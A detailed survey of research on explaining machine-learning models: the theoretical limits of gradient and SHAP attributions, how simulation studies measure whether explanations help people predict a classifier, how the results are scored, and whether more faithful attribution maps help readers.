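The gradient predicts the effect of small changes, but a user who sees only the gradient doesn't know how small the change has to be. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) analyse this problem in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* by measuring how much an explanation narrows down what the model could be. They start with every function the user considers possible and keep those that match the model's output at the input. Then they keep only those that would also produce the same explanation. An explanation counts as informative if this last step makes the set of functions less complex, where complexity is measured by how well the functions in a set can fit randomly chosen labels.

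If the model could be any differentiable function (roughly, any function with a well-defined slope everywhere), its gradient at one input is not informative about its behaviour elsewhere. Günther and colleagues prove this by keeping the model's values fixed at any finite collection of other inputs and bending it in a tiny region around the explained input until the gradient takes the value they want. Bilodeau and colleagues do nearly the reverse. They keep the model fixed near the input and change it far away until the attribution takes the value they want, which shows that a score based on distant behaviour can miss what happens nearby.

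They prove a similar result for SHAP when the model could be a decision tree of any depth, and it holds even for models that add up a separate deep tree for each feature. SHAP is most accurate for these models, because it recovers exactly how much each tree contributes to the output relative to its average contribution. But these correct values leave the set of possible models just as complex, because a deep tree can have any value at almost every other input.

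Explanations become informative when the user knows that the model is simple in a way that suits the explanation method. SHAP is informative for trees of limited depth. Gradients are informative if the model's slopes are limited both in size and in how fast they can change, but a limit on size alone is not enough. Developers could also supply the missing knowledge with the explanation, for instance by certifying that the gradient changes by no more than a stated amount within a stated distance of the input. Günther and colleagues show that such a certificate makes a gradient informative even when the user knows only that the slopes are limited in size.

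An explanation needs to narrow the possibilities only slightly to count as "informative". However, training does not produce arbitrary functions, and a typical classifier may be much smoother than the worst case. The results are about tabular data, but Günther and colleagues point to a pattern in image classification that fits them. Networks trained to resist small disturbances of the input often have gradient maps that people can interpret, while those of ordinary networks are often just noise.

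### Other kinds of attribution

SHAP values from many inputs can reveal more about a model than values from one input, and scientists often drop a feature if its SHAP values average near zero over a whole dataset. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) shows that this can remove a feature that affects the output. In its example, all the data lie on a ring, and one feature has a SHAP value of zero at every point of the ring even though the output clearly depends on it. This happens because SHAP fills in absent features with values from other data points, which produces combinations that lie off the ring, and the function's values there cancel out the feature's effect.

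They also prove that a feature is safe to drop if its SHAP value is zero for every combination of values that the features could take independently of one another, because the output then does not depend on that feature. In practice, users can shuffle each column of the data separately before computing the values. This works better for tables than for photographs. Shuffling each pixel separately across many photographs would produce coloured static, and a pixel might then get a high score because of how the classifier responds to static. A score of zero would still be trustworthy, but few pixels are likely to get one.

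Another response is to give up completeness and linearity. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) trains an ordering of a language model's internal components to minimise an error that the user defines. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the ordering unchanged, so the scores do not have to add up to any particular total, and the theorem does not apply. The paper also presents its method as the kind of solution that Bilodeau and colleagues had called for, one that optimises the user's task directly. But avoiding the theorem is not evidence that a method succeeds. An ordering trained to show which components a model needs to keep its behaviour may not show what happens when one of them becomes slightly stronger.

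Methods that give each feature a single score also have trouble with features that interact. For the product x₁·x₂ at (2, 3), setting either input or both to 0 lowers the output by 6. To match all three results, each score would have to be 6 and the two would have to add up to 6, which is impossible. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves lower bounds on the resulting error of any attribution method for simple polynomials. It also conjectures that for products like this one, the total error over all possible deletions grows exponentially with the number of features.

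### Asking the model directly

Anyone who can run the model can check more directly by changing the input and looking at the new output. For f, one more evaluation at x = 1.1 shows that the output rises, which no complete attribution could have revealed. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely, then answering it with repeated evaluations like this one. They prove that enough evaluations give reliable answers, and argue that this simple approach can outperform many elaborate attribution methods.

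Broader questions take more evaluations of the model. By their calculation, a question about ten pixels takes about 20,000, which is practical for most classifiers. But the number grows exponentially with the number of pixels, because they can change together in many combinations. Covering all 50,176 pixels of the husky photograph this way would be impossible.

A user can answer a narrow question, such as whether the classifier would still predict "wolf" if grass replaced the snow, by editing the photograph and running the classifier once. Occlusion works on the same principle, but a classifier may respond differently to a grey square than to grass. The user also has to think of the right change to try, and a map that highlights the snow could suggest it.

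## How researchers test whether people can predict a model

A map that highlights snow may lead a person to suspect that the classifier relies on snow. Researchers run simulation tests to find out whether such hunches improve people's predictions of the classifier's output.

### A test from start to finish

Suppose researchers want to know whether attribution maps help people predict the classifier that relies on snow. They could run a forward simulation test in four steps:

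1. They recruit 80 people, explain the task, and screen out anyone who fails a short quiz about it. They assign half of the rest at random to a map group and half to a no-explanation group.
2. Everyone studies the same 16 photographs, each with the classifier's answer beside it. The map group also sees an attribution map for each photograph.
3. Everyone gets 20 new photographs, without maps or answers, and predicts the classifier's answer for each.
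4. The researchers run the classifier on the new photographs and count the matches. If the no-explanation group gets 70% right and the map group 75%, a statistical test shows how easily chance alone could have produced the difference.

The no-explanation group is necessary because people also learn from the examples. Someone who sees 16 photographs with the model's answers may notice the snow without any map, so only the difference between the groups measures what the maps add.

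Baer and colleagues had participants make predictions during training as well as testing, with 20 training trials with feedback followed by 20 test trials without it. In counterfactual simulation tests, participants already know the model's answers for the original photographs and predict its answers for altered versions.

### Explanations that leak the answer

People who can see an explanation of the output they are predicting may be able to read the answer off it. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, give the example of LIME, a method that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced. LIME fits a simple weighted sum to the model's outputs near one input, and its display includes an estimate of the model's probability. A user can copy the answer from this estimate without understanding the model. Leaks can also be indirect, as with the software that printed its random numbers on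 grey paper for every "wolf".

The usual remedy is to show explanations only for the training examples. In a counterfactual test, the explanation can stay on screen because it concerns the original input rather than the altered one.

Hiding explanations makes the test partly a test of memory. Some of Hase and Bansal's users said they struggled to remember what they had learned from the 16 examples. Later designs reduce this problem. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), Arora, Pruthi and colleagues gave participants one test item after every two training items. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues left the examples and their maps on screen while participants judged a new image that had no map.

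Another approach is to allow leaks and correct for them in the score. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) sorts the test items by whether the explanation alone is enough to predict the output. It then measures how much the explanations help in each group and averages the results with equal weight. Suppose 80 of 100 items leak, and explanations add 10 points of accuracy on those but nothing on the other 20. The ordinary gain is 8 points, while the adjusted gain is 5.

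### Practice effects

People get better at predicting a model just by spending more time with it. This can distort a test in which the same people make predictions first without explanations and then with them. In Hase and Bansal's forward test, which had this design, users studied 16 examples, made predictions, studied the same examples again with explanations, and then predicted the same test items again. This design compares each person with their own earlier performance, so differences in ability between people matter less.

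Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement to the explanations. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) object that seeing the same items twice, always in the same order, creates learning effects. They assign different people to each condition instead. Hase and Bansal did not include a group that went through both rounds without explanations, which would have shown how much practice alone improved scores. Since practice should usually raise scores, this flaw casts more doubt on their positive results than on their failures to find a benefit.

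Colin and colleagues also gave a control group maps of whatever tends to catch the eye in a picture, computed without the classifier. If these maps helped as much as real attribution maps, the benefit would come from highlighting in general, not from information about the model.

### Predicting the truth, and items that are too easy

People who recognise the animal in a photograph can usually predict a good classifier's output without learning anything about the classifier. Hase and Bansal prevented this by choosing test items so that the model was wrong on half of them. Someone who always gave the true label would therefore score 50%. In their counterfactual test, the alteration changed the model's output half of the time, so always predicting "no change" would not work either. A balanced test contains far more errors than a person would meet in ordinary use, so the accuracy figures apply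 only to the test. Colin and colleagues leave the true labels out of the training examples, because participants don't need them and may be biased by them.

Researchers can also choose a task on which people have little prior knowledge. Arora and colleagues used models that detect fake hotel reviews, a task people get right only about 60% of the time. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, invented two species of block-shaped animals, so no participant could have seen them before.

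Researchers cannot learn whether an explanation is useful from a test item that everyone gets right without help, or from one that nobody can get right. In pilot studies, Alqaraawi and colleagues found that people could easily predict the classifier when its score for a category was high, but could hardly predict it when the score was close to the detection threshold, so they picked test images with scores in between. Sixt and colleagues first ran a separate study to check that their task left room for improvement. Given just the model's outputs, only 49% of the 43 people kept in the analysis noticed that the model relied on the animals' colour.

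### Three ways to score the same result

Let a₀ be the accuracy without explanations and a₁ the accuracy with them. Researchers report the benefit of the explanations in at least three ways:

- The gain, a₁ − a₀, is the number of percentage points that explanations add.
- The ratio, a₁ / a₀, compares the two accuracies. Colin and colleagues use it.
- The share of errors removed, (a₁ − a₀) / (1 − a₀), is the gain divided by the largest gain possible. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, call it the normalized simulatability gain.

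If accuracy rises from 70% to 75%, the gain is 5 points, the ratio is 1.07, and explanations have removed 5 of the 30 points of error, or 17%. The same gain looks different from other starting points:

| Accuracy without and with explanations | Gain | Ratio | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 55% | 5 points | 1.10 | 10% |
| 70% and 75% | 5 points | 1.07 | 17% |
| 90% and 95% | 5 points | 1.06 | 50% |

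The ratio tends to be higher on tests with low starting accuracy, and the share of errors removed has the opposite bias. Mayne and colleagues divide the gain in accuracy by the possible gain because a reader who already predicts well has little room to improve, but they warn that the result becomes unstable when few errors remain. If a group gets 48 of 50 predictions right without explanations and 49 with them, one extra correct answer has removed half of the errors.

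Mayne and colleagues used language models as the readers. Tests with people are hard to scale, but *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) reports that automated simulators can make their predictions without using the explanation.

### What people learn from examples alone

Most published tests with people used older models, from image networks of the 2010s to GPT-4. Newer models make fewer mistakes on the same tasks, so the accuracy figures may not apply to them.

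*Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues, 2018) studied visual question answering, in which a model receives a photograph and a question about it. The model chose from 1,000 possible answers. Each of 280 crowdworkers saw one question, such as "Is it raining?", with 50 training photographs and 50 test photographs. Some predicted whether the model would answer correctly, and others predicted its exact answer. For the exact-answer task, the researchers paired questions with random photographs. A question about the colour of an umbrella often came with a picture that had no umbrella, so looking for the correct answer gave workers little help in predicting the model's.

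People got much better at predicting the model when they saw its actual behaviour after each training prediction. Their accuracy rose by 13 points from 62.7% for predicting success or failure, and from 21.3% to 51.1% for predicting the exact answer. They had learned some of the patterns in its answers. For example, the model often answered "no" to "Is it raining?" whatever the photograph showed, and it answered "What time is it?" with words like "daytime" instead of a clock time.

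The researchers also tested three kinds of explanation. The first was a bar chart of the model's confidence in its top five answers, without the answers. The second was an attention map, which shows how strongly the model weights each part of the photograph and each word of the question. The third was Grad-CAM. None made a statistically significant difference, whether people saw them with feedback, without feedback, or only during training.

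Yet the Grad-CAM maps seemed to contain useful information. A small neural network given the question and the Grad-CAM map predicted the model's failures with 73% accuracy, compared with 65% for a network given a summary of the image instead of the map. These networks had trained on two-thirds of the dataset's validation set, while each person had only 50 examples. A map can therefore contain information about a model's behaviour that a person cannot extract in one short session. People may also find patterns that aren't there, as the researchers noticed themselves doing when they tried the task.

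### Five kinds of explanation for text and tables

Hase and Bansal found clear benefits in two settings. They used two prediction tasks: whether an excerpt from a film review was positive or negative, and whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, given a table of facts about them. They compared five kinds of explanation:

- LIME lists the features with the largest weights in its simple local model.
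- Anchor gives a rule, such as the presence of a certain word, under which the model very probably keeps its answer.
- Decision Boundary edits the input step by step until the model's answer changes.
- Prototype uses a model that classifies by similarity to stored cases, and shows the most similar case.
- Composite combines the other four.

Thirty-two students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics gave 2,166 responses. LIME raised their accuracy in predicting the model on tabular data by 11.25 percentage points, from an average of about 71%. Prototype raised their accuracy on counterfactual tests by 9.53 points, from about 63%.

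The choice of score affects how large these benefits look. On the tables, LIME multiplied accuracy by about 1.16 and removed roughly 38% of the errors. In Chandrasekaran and colleagues' study, feedback on exact answers also removed 38% of the errors, but the gain in accuracy was much larger, at 30 points, or 2.40 times the original accuracy.

For the other combinations of method and test, the estimated changes ranged from a loss of 2.6 points to a gain of 7.4. The margins of error were about 8 to 13 points, so these results don't show that the explanations were useless. For Composite on counterfactual tests, the data are consistent with anything from a loss of 2 points to a gain of nearly 17. The positive results also call for some caution because, with 20 comparisons, about one would be expected to look significant by chance.

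An explanation can fail to cover the case a person has to predict. In one item from the counterfactual test, the model rated a review as positive, and Anchor attributed this to the word "bittersweet". The altered review replaced that word with "teary" and changed two others, and the model rated it as negative. Anchor's rule applies only to reviews that contain "bittersweet", so it gave users no basis for predicting the new rating.

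### Attribution maps and image classifiers

Alqaraawi and colleagues found a small benefit from attribution maps. They made the maps with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes a network's output back through its layers to the pixels. In the study, 64 people with a technical background predicted whether a classifier that could detect 20 kinds of object would detect a cat or a horse in each of 14 images. For each image, participants saw 12 similar examples: six correct detections, three misses and three false alarms. Half of the participants saw maps for the examples, and half, chosen independently, saw bar charts of the classifier's scores.

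People with maps predicted 60.7% of the outputs correctly, compared with 55.1% for those without. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.045), but it amounted to less than one extra correct answer per person over the 14 images. The bar charts had no significant effect. On images that the classifier got wrong, people predicted its output less than half the time, with or without maps. They expected the classifier to be right in 67% of cases, although it was right in only 43%.

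The maps had a clearer effect on what people noticed. When participants listed features they thought the classifier used, 84% of those named by the group with maps were things a map can highlight, such as ears or legs, compared with 55% in the group without maps. A person can notice a feature without knowing how much it matters to the classifier, or what the classifier will do when the feature appears at a different angle or size. The maps may also have drawn attention away from properties such as contrast or lighting, which have no particular location in the picture.

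Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023), in *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, asked whether a better map would help more. They compared SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM with an artificial "oracle" map, which they drew by simple rules to point to the right answer. Their 43 participants, all with some experience of machine learning, did two tasks:

- In model selection, they judged which of two models was more likely to be right about an image. One detected buses and trains. The other was meant to do the same, but its training data was mislabelled and it had learned to detect cars, vans and trucks.
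- In counterfactual simulation, they predicted whether blurring part of an image would change a model's answer.

Each task had 32 training examples and 12 questions about individual images. Participants saw either no maps, maps during training only, or maps throughout. None of the maps led to a significant improvement:

| Maps shown | Model selection | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 56.9% |
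| Oracle, training only | 72.2% | 54.2% |
| Oracle, throughout | 75.6% | 68.1% |

In model selection, the difference between the two models' oracle maps always revealed the answer, but people who had these maps throughout still got about a quarter of the questions wrong. They interpreted the maps in many different ways, and most did not work out the rule behind them.

However, the study is too small to rule out a substantial benefit. With about six people in each setting, even the oracle map's 11-point gain in counterfactual simulation could easily have been due to chance.

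The oracle map did improve people's descriptions of the models after the model selection task. Of the people who had seen it, 42% mentioned that one model reacted to cars, compared with 17% of those without maps. In counterfactual simulation, people with maps were less likely to describe the most useful pattern, which was that blurring did not change the answer when the model had found no bus or train. This pattern was described by 83% of the people without maps, 33% of those with oracle maps, and 13% of those with SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM. The groups were small, and the 17% and 83% represent one and five people out of six.

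### Asking people to edit an input or find a bias

People may learn something about a model that doesn't show up when they predict its outputs. Arora and colleagues therefore had 173 participants guess whether a model would classify each hotel review as genuine or fake, then edit the review to lower the model's confidence in its answer without changing what the review said about the stay. The screen showed the effect of each edit. Participants saw explanations only during training, and only after guessing.

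None of the explanations significantly improved the guesses. The main model was BERT, a language model from 2018. People guessed its answers correctly 57.1% of the time without explanations, and between 55.7% and 60.5% with them, depending on the kind. They did no better with a much simpler model that adds up a weight for each word, even when training included the exact weights.

In the editing task, by contrast, the most useful explanations came from a simple word-weight model that the researchers had trained to imitate BERT. Participants saw the 20 words that counted most towards each answer, along with highlighted words in the review. In the test phase, without these explanations, these participants lowered BERT's confidence by 23.6 points on average, compared with 9.2 points for the no-explanation group. They reversed its answer on 31.6% of reviews, compared with 12.4% for the no-explanation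 group. LIME and Integrated Gradients, which highlight words in one review at a time, brought no significant improvement in the test phase.

The people who edited well correctly guessed only 55.7% of BERT's answers, slightly fewer than the group without explanations, so a test of prediction alone would not have shown what they had learned. Someone can lower the model's confidence by knowing only a few influential words, but predicting its answer requires weighing all the words in the review.

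Sixt and colleagues tested whether people could find a model's biases. They recruited 240 people and asked them to judge whether each of five attributes, such as the position of an animal's legs or its colour, was relevant to the model. The comparison group saw 50 images sorted by the model's output, which is more help than many no-explanation groups get. A second group saw counterfactual images, which show how a picture would have to change to raise or lower the output. A third group received concept-based explanations and did much worse than the other two. The researchers registered their hypotheses and main analysis in advance.

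Overall accuracy was 84.5% with counterfactual images and 80.8% with the sorted images, a difference that was not significant. The counterfactual images did help people find the model's main feature, the legs (100% compared with 86%), and its colour bias (82% compared with 59%). But they made people less accurate about the background, which the model hardly used (79% compared with 96%). The background changed very slightly along with the relevant features, and some participants took this as a sign that it mattered.

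### Ratings and confidence

Hase and Bansal found no evidence that people predicted a model's output better after explanations they had rated highly. Users rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for how well it showed the reasons for the model's output, which is much easier than testing their predictions. Composite explanations got some of the highest ratings without clearly improving predictions.

A test with a language model found a similar gap between confidence and accuracy. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed 28 volunteers a yes-or-no question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question. They asked them to predict GPT-4's answer to the follow-up rather than give their own. The volunteers did this first without and then with GPT-4's explanation of its first answer. With the explanation, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their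 average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5.

How much explanations helped depended on the follow-up question. When the researchers had added background facts to the original question, explanations raised accuracy from 76% to 82%. Explanations helped most when they stated a criterion that people could apply to the new question. When the follow-up barely differed from the original, many people could already predict the answer by assuming that the model would repeat itself. Some explanations contained a convincing but irrelevant detail that led people to abandon a correct prediction.

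### Predicting a model and deciding with it

People who use a model to make decisions usually want to decide correctly, and predicting the model is at most a means to that. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared the two goals using photographs of meals. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients on each plate, and it was right 75% of the time. It explained its answers either by showing four similar plates or by listing the ingredients it had recognised.

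In one experiment, 183 people were told the true fat content and predicted the AI's answer. They were right 64% of the time with either kind of explanation. In the other, 102 people judged the fat content themselves. They were right 46% of the time without the AI, 68% with its recommendations alone, and 74% with recommendations and explanations. Adding explanations improved decisions, but people still did no better than the AI would have done alone.

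When the AI was wrong, people who saw similar plates still made the right decision 63% of the time, compared with 48% for people who saw lists of ingredients. The prediction experiment had shown no sign of this difference. People trusted the AI with similar plates more when predicting its answers, but trusted the AI with ingredient lists more when making their own decisions.

Buçinca and colleagues suggest that the results differ because people have to study the explanation to make a prediction, but can skip it and accept the recommendation when making a decision. A smaller study fits this account. Its 11 participants made their own decisions but had to think aloud, which probably made them pay more attention to the explanations. Most preferred the similar plates, as people in the prediction experiment had.

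## Whether more faithful maps help people more

Researchers who improve a map's fidelity usually assume its readers will benefit. Testing this with a trained classifier is difficult because nobody knows exactly how faithful each map is. Baer and colleagues avoided the problem by simulating both the data and the AI, so they could set the fidelity themselves.

### A test with known fidelity

The 200 participants saw curves instead of photographs. Each curve rose and fell at random over 200 points, and the researchers added a peak or a valley 30 points wide somewhere along it. The simulated AI put curves with an added peak in Class A and curves with an added valley in Class B. The random variation produced peaks and valleys of about the same size, so the added one was hard to see. A coloured overlay, made to look like a noisy attribution map, highlighted its position.

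For one group, the highlight covered the whole added feature. For the other three groups, the researchers slid it sideways to cover only 85%, 70% or 55% of the feature, so that part of the highlight fell on an irrelevant stretch of curve. The highlights otherwise looked alike. They stayed on screen during the test but did not reveal the answer, because they showed where the feature was, not whether it was a peak or a valley. Someone who guessed would be right half the time.

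| Overlap with the true feature | Mean prediction accuracy | Participants who named the right feature |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Fidelity clearly affected accuracy, which was 14.6 points lower at 70% overlap than at 100%. The drop between 85% and 70% overlap was also statistically significant. Going from 70% to 55% made little difference, and the researchers could rule out a further loss of 10 points or more. They interpret this as a threshold somewhere between 100% and 70% overlap, below which the highlights stop helping. But accuracy at 70% overlap was already close to chance and had little room to fall, so a steady decline that levelled off near 50% accuracy would look much the same.

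The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive. The estimated loss was 6.6 points, but the data were consistent with anything from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. This gap matters in practice because, as Baer and colleagues note, real attribution methods could plausibly differ by about this much.

Even fully correct highlights helped only some people. Of the 51 participants who saw them, 23 got at least 16 of the 20 test curves right, while many of the others stayed near chance. With 70% or 55% overlap, nobody got more than 15 right. Lower fidelity therefore reduced the number of people who learned to predict the AI, rather than slightly lowering everyone's score.

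Few participants could say what the AI was looking for. Of the 23 good predictors in the fully correct group, 12 named the peaks and valleys, nine described a wrong pattern, and two reported no pattern. Some may have learned to match a shape under the highlight to a class without being able to say how, since abstract curves are hard to describe. Others seem to have struggled with the format. Across all four groups, 23 people described only the coloured overlay and not the curve beneath it.

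A displaced highlight can also lead readers to infer a false rule. If it no longer covers the peak, it may mark a stretch where the curve is rising, and a careful reader could conclude that the AI relies on the trend. Such readers would not necessarily notice a problem. At 70% overlap, 40% of participants still agreed that they understood how the AI worked, and at 55% overlap, 37% did, compared with 59% of those who saw fully correct highlights.

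The groups in this experiment differed only in where the highlights lay, so fidelity must have caused the differences in results beyond chance. A comparison of real attribution methods cannot establish this, because their maps also differ in sharpness, colour and detail.

That control made the study less realistic. The simulated AI used one simple rule and never made a mistake, and its maps could be wrong only by being displaced, whereas a real map might miss one of several cues or highlight extra ones. The study also had no group without explanations, so the near-chance scores could mean either that poor maps carried too little information or that they drew attention to the wrong place. With photographs, people's prior knowledge may also compensate for a poor map.

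### Six methods on three tasks

Colin and colleagues used photographs and trained classifiers. They recruited 1,150 people online, screened out those who failed a practice session, a quiz or later attention checks, and analysed the answers of about 240 people for each of three tasks:

- Husky or wolf: the researchers trained a classifier on biased photographs so that it relied on the background, as Ribeiro and colleagues had done. Participants had to discover the bias.
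- Leaf families: a classifier distinguished leaves of the birch family from leaves of the staff-vine family. The researchers chose these two because their outlines don't give them away, so participants had to notice finer features such as veins and edges.
- Foxes: a standard ImageNet network often confused kit foxes with red foxes. Participants had to work out which answer it would give, including when it was wrong.

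In the husky and fox tasks, the classifier was wrong about half of the photographs.

Each task had eight groups of about 30 people. Six groups each saw maps from a different attribution method: the plain gradient, the gradient multiplied by the pixel values, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, occlusion or Grad-CAM. A no-explanation group saw only the classifier's answers, and a control group saw maps of eye-catching areas unrelated to the classifier. In each of three rounds, everyone studied five examples and then predicted the classifier's answers for seven new images, which had no maps.

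For each of the three rounds, the researchers divided accuracy with maps by accuracy without them. Their Utility score is the area under the curve of these ratios, which here is close to their average. A score of 1 means the maps made no difference. Bold scores in the table mark methods that did significantly better than no explanation.

| Maps shown during training | Husky or wolf | Leaf families | Foxes |
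|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | **1.34** | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | **1.22** | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | **1.20** | **1.13** | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | **1.11** | 0.98 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | **1.13** | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Control map | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

For huskies and wolves, Grad-CAM raised people's average accuracy over the three rounds from 61.6% without maps to 82.5%. For the leaves, SmoothGrad raised accuracy from 75.2% to 85.0%. The Utility scores exaggerate the difference between these results because ratios tend to be higher when the starting accuracy is low. Measured by the share of errors removed, the results are 54% for Grad-CAM and 40% for SmoothGrad.

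None of the maps helped with the foxes. People averaged 59.9% without maps and between 53.7% and 60.0% with them, and the differences between groups were not significant.

Highlighting alone did not produce the benefits, since the control map scored slightly below 1 in two tasks and slightly above 1 in the other. The drops were small, and Colin and colleagues report no significant difference between the control and no-explanation groups, though they conclude that a wrong explanation is worse than none.

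No method was best in every case. Plain gradient maps were close to useless for the huskies but tied for best on the leaves. The researchers suggest that each method suits features of a certain size. A gradient map breaks a large patch of snow into scattered specks, which makes it hard to see that the whole background matters, but it can pick out a thin vein. Grad-CAM's grid marks a background well but is too coarse for a vein. This explanation is plausible but untested, and the methods scored similarly on the leaves.

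Results in other studies also depend on the task. Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 user studies of attribution maps for images, 47 of which included a comparison without maps. Of those, 55% reported a benefit, 70% no effect and 30% harm. The percentages add up to more than 100 because many studies reported several outcomes, and they don't reflect how large or reliable the effects were. Only about half of the 68 studies reported any statistical analysis.

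Müller found that maps helped most consistently when people had to detect a bias or a bug. When people had to understand why an AI misclassified images, all three studies of that task found that maps did not help, although two of them came from overlapping teams. The choice of attribution method mattered surprisingly little compared with the task.

The review also found that maps tended to help people predict an AI when it was wrong, perhaps because they reminded people that images easy for a person can be hard for an AI. When people worked with an AI but had to classify the images themselves, maps tended to help only when the AI was right.

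### Why the maps failed on the foxes

After seeing these results, Colin and colleagues looked for a property of the maps that could explain the failure. They considered low fidelity, visual complexity, and similarity between the regions highlighted for the two classes.

They measured fidelity with the deletion test. By this test, the fox maps were no less faithful than the maps that had helped people in the other tasks. For the huskies and leaves, the relationship between fidelity and usefulness was weak and, if anything, negative, with some of the least useful methods getting the best deletion scores. Two other fidelity metrics, one of them the insertion test, were no better at predicting which maps would help.

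The two studies varied different things, so this result does not necessarily contradict the experiment with curves. Baer and colleagues changed how well a highlight matched a known cause. Colin and colleagues did not know the true cause of each answer, so they relied on a deletion score, which also depends on how the test fills in deleted pixels and on the shape of the map. The weak relationship may therefore be due more to the deletion score than to fidelity itself. The six methods also produced very different-looking pictures, which could have hidden an effect of fidelity.

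A map might also be faithful but too complicated to read. An ideal measure of complexity would be Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that could produce the map, but nobody can compute this in general. The researchers approximated it by compressing each map as a JPEG, since a busy picture takes more data to store than a simple one. Simpler maps were clearly more useful for the huskies, but the leaves showed no clear pattern. The fox maps were no more complex than the others, so complexity could not account for the failure.

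Similarity between image patches fitted the results better. For each method, the researchers took small patches from the highest-scoring places in images of both classes. They compared the patches using LPIPS, which approximates how different two pieces of an image look to a person, and converted the result into a similarity score.

A reader can see the difference at once if a map highlights snow for one class and grass for the other. But if it highlights the face for both kinds of fox, the reader still doesn't know which detail of the face determines the model's answer.

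Similarity ranged from 0.24 to 0.31 for the huskies and wolves, from 0.38 to 0.41 for the foxes, and from 0.28 to 0.44 for the leaves. Across all 18 combinations of method and task, the published similarity and Utility scores have a correlation of about −0.75, so maps tended to be less useful when the highlighted regions looked alike.

Colin and colleagues suggest that attribution maps may stop being useful above a certain level of similarity, but the results on the leaves make it hard to say where that level would be. Integrated Gradients had a similarity of 0.411 on the leaves, as high as any fox map, and still helped people significantly. The gradient multiplied by the input fits the suggestion better, because it had the highest similarity of all, 0.44, and the lowest Utility of the six methods on the leaves.

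The correlation is also weaker evidence than 18 points might suggest. The researchers looked for it after the fact, and the points come from only three tasks, which differed in their classifiers, their images and how well people did without maps.

Alternatively, the fox classifier may have followed no rule simple enough to learn from 15 examples. The no-explanation group's accuracy on the foxes was 58.8% in both the first and last rounds, while on the leaves it rose from 70.1% to 78.6%. A direct test would keep the classifier and the task the same and vary only how alike the highlighted regions look.

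### Whether fidelity scores predict human results

Developers usually choose between attribution methods using automated metrics. Fourteen of the studies in Müller's review also compared people's performance with such metrics, and the review concludes that the two typically diverge. The implications for fidelity depend on what each metric measured and what task people performed.

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, tested whether people judge a classifier's labels more accurately when the map better matches the object's location. They showed 320 laypeople photographs with the classifier's label and confidence, and asked whether each label was correct. Some participants also saw a map. For correctly classified photographs, they compared people's accuracy with how well the map matched a box drawn around the object, using the pointing game and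 two related measures. The highest correlation was 0.22, for Grad-CAM on ImageNet photographs. For Grad-CAM on dog breeds, and for another method on both sets of photographs, correlations were between −0.12 and 0.07.

This result is unsurprising, because people who recognise the object can check the label without a map. The low correlations also don't show that fidelity is unimportant, because overlap with a box doesn't measure fidelity.

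A more informative comparison in the same study used maps from a program that finds the most prominent object in a picture. These maps contain no information about the classifier, so they cannot be faithful to it. The study compared them with Grad-CAM and with Extremal Perturbation, which searches for a small set of pixels that keeps the category's score high. On a mix of ordinary ImageNet photographs and ones altered to fool the classifier, people judged 72.1% of the labels correctly with the prominent-object maps, 72.6% with Grad-CAM and 73.9% with Extremal Perturbation. The differences between the three were not significant. People who saw only the label and the classifier's confidence in it judged 72.4% correctly.

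When the researchers weighted the results to match the ordinary photographs in ImageNet, all three kinds of map raised accuracy by roughly 2 to 4 points over the label and confidence alone. The maps that ignored the classifier also raised accuracy, so fidelity cannot explain the gain. Pointing out the main object may have made people look at it more carefully.

Showing people three similar training photographs of the predicted category worked better on the mixed set, with an accuracy of 76.1%. If the classifier mistook one bird for another, people could see that the examples had different colours. But Grad-CAM often highlighted the main object whether the label was right or wrong. Such a map can still be faithful if the classifier used the whole animal.

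On the dog breeds, which most participants didn't know well, accuracy on the mixed set fell from 61.7% without an explanation to 56.7% with Extremal Perturbation and 57.2% with similar photographs. Nguyen and colleagues found that both kinds of explanation tended to make people accept the classifier's wrong answers when the photographs had been altered.

In some tests, a method can help people for reasons unrelated to the model. In *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning With and Without Humans* (Biessmann and Refiano, 2021), 62 people judged whether partly hidden faces were happy or angry. The researchers revealed the pixels that an attribution method had ranked highest, starting with 5% of the picture and ending with 60%. People did best with Guided Backprop, followed by layer-wise relevance propagation and the plain gradient. The classifier's accuracy on the same partly hidden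 faces gave no consistent ranking of the methods.

This test measures how easily a person can recognise an expression from the selected pixels, which requires no understanding of the classifier. Guided Backprop tends to trace outlines, and an outline of a mouth is often enough to recognise a smile. In their sanity checks, Adebayo and colleagues found that Guided Backprop's maps barely changed when they randomised the network's weights, so people might have done just as well with maps of an untrained network.

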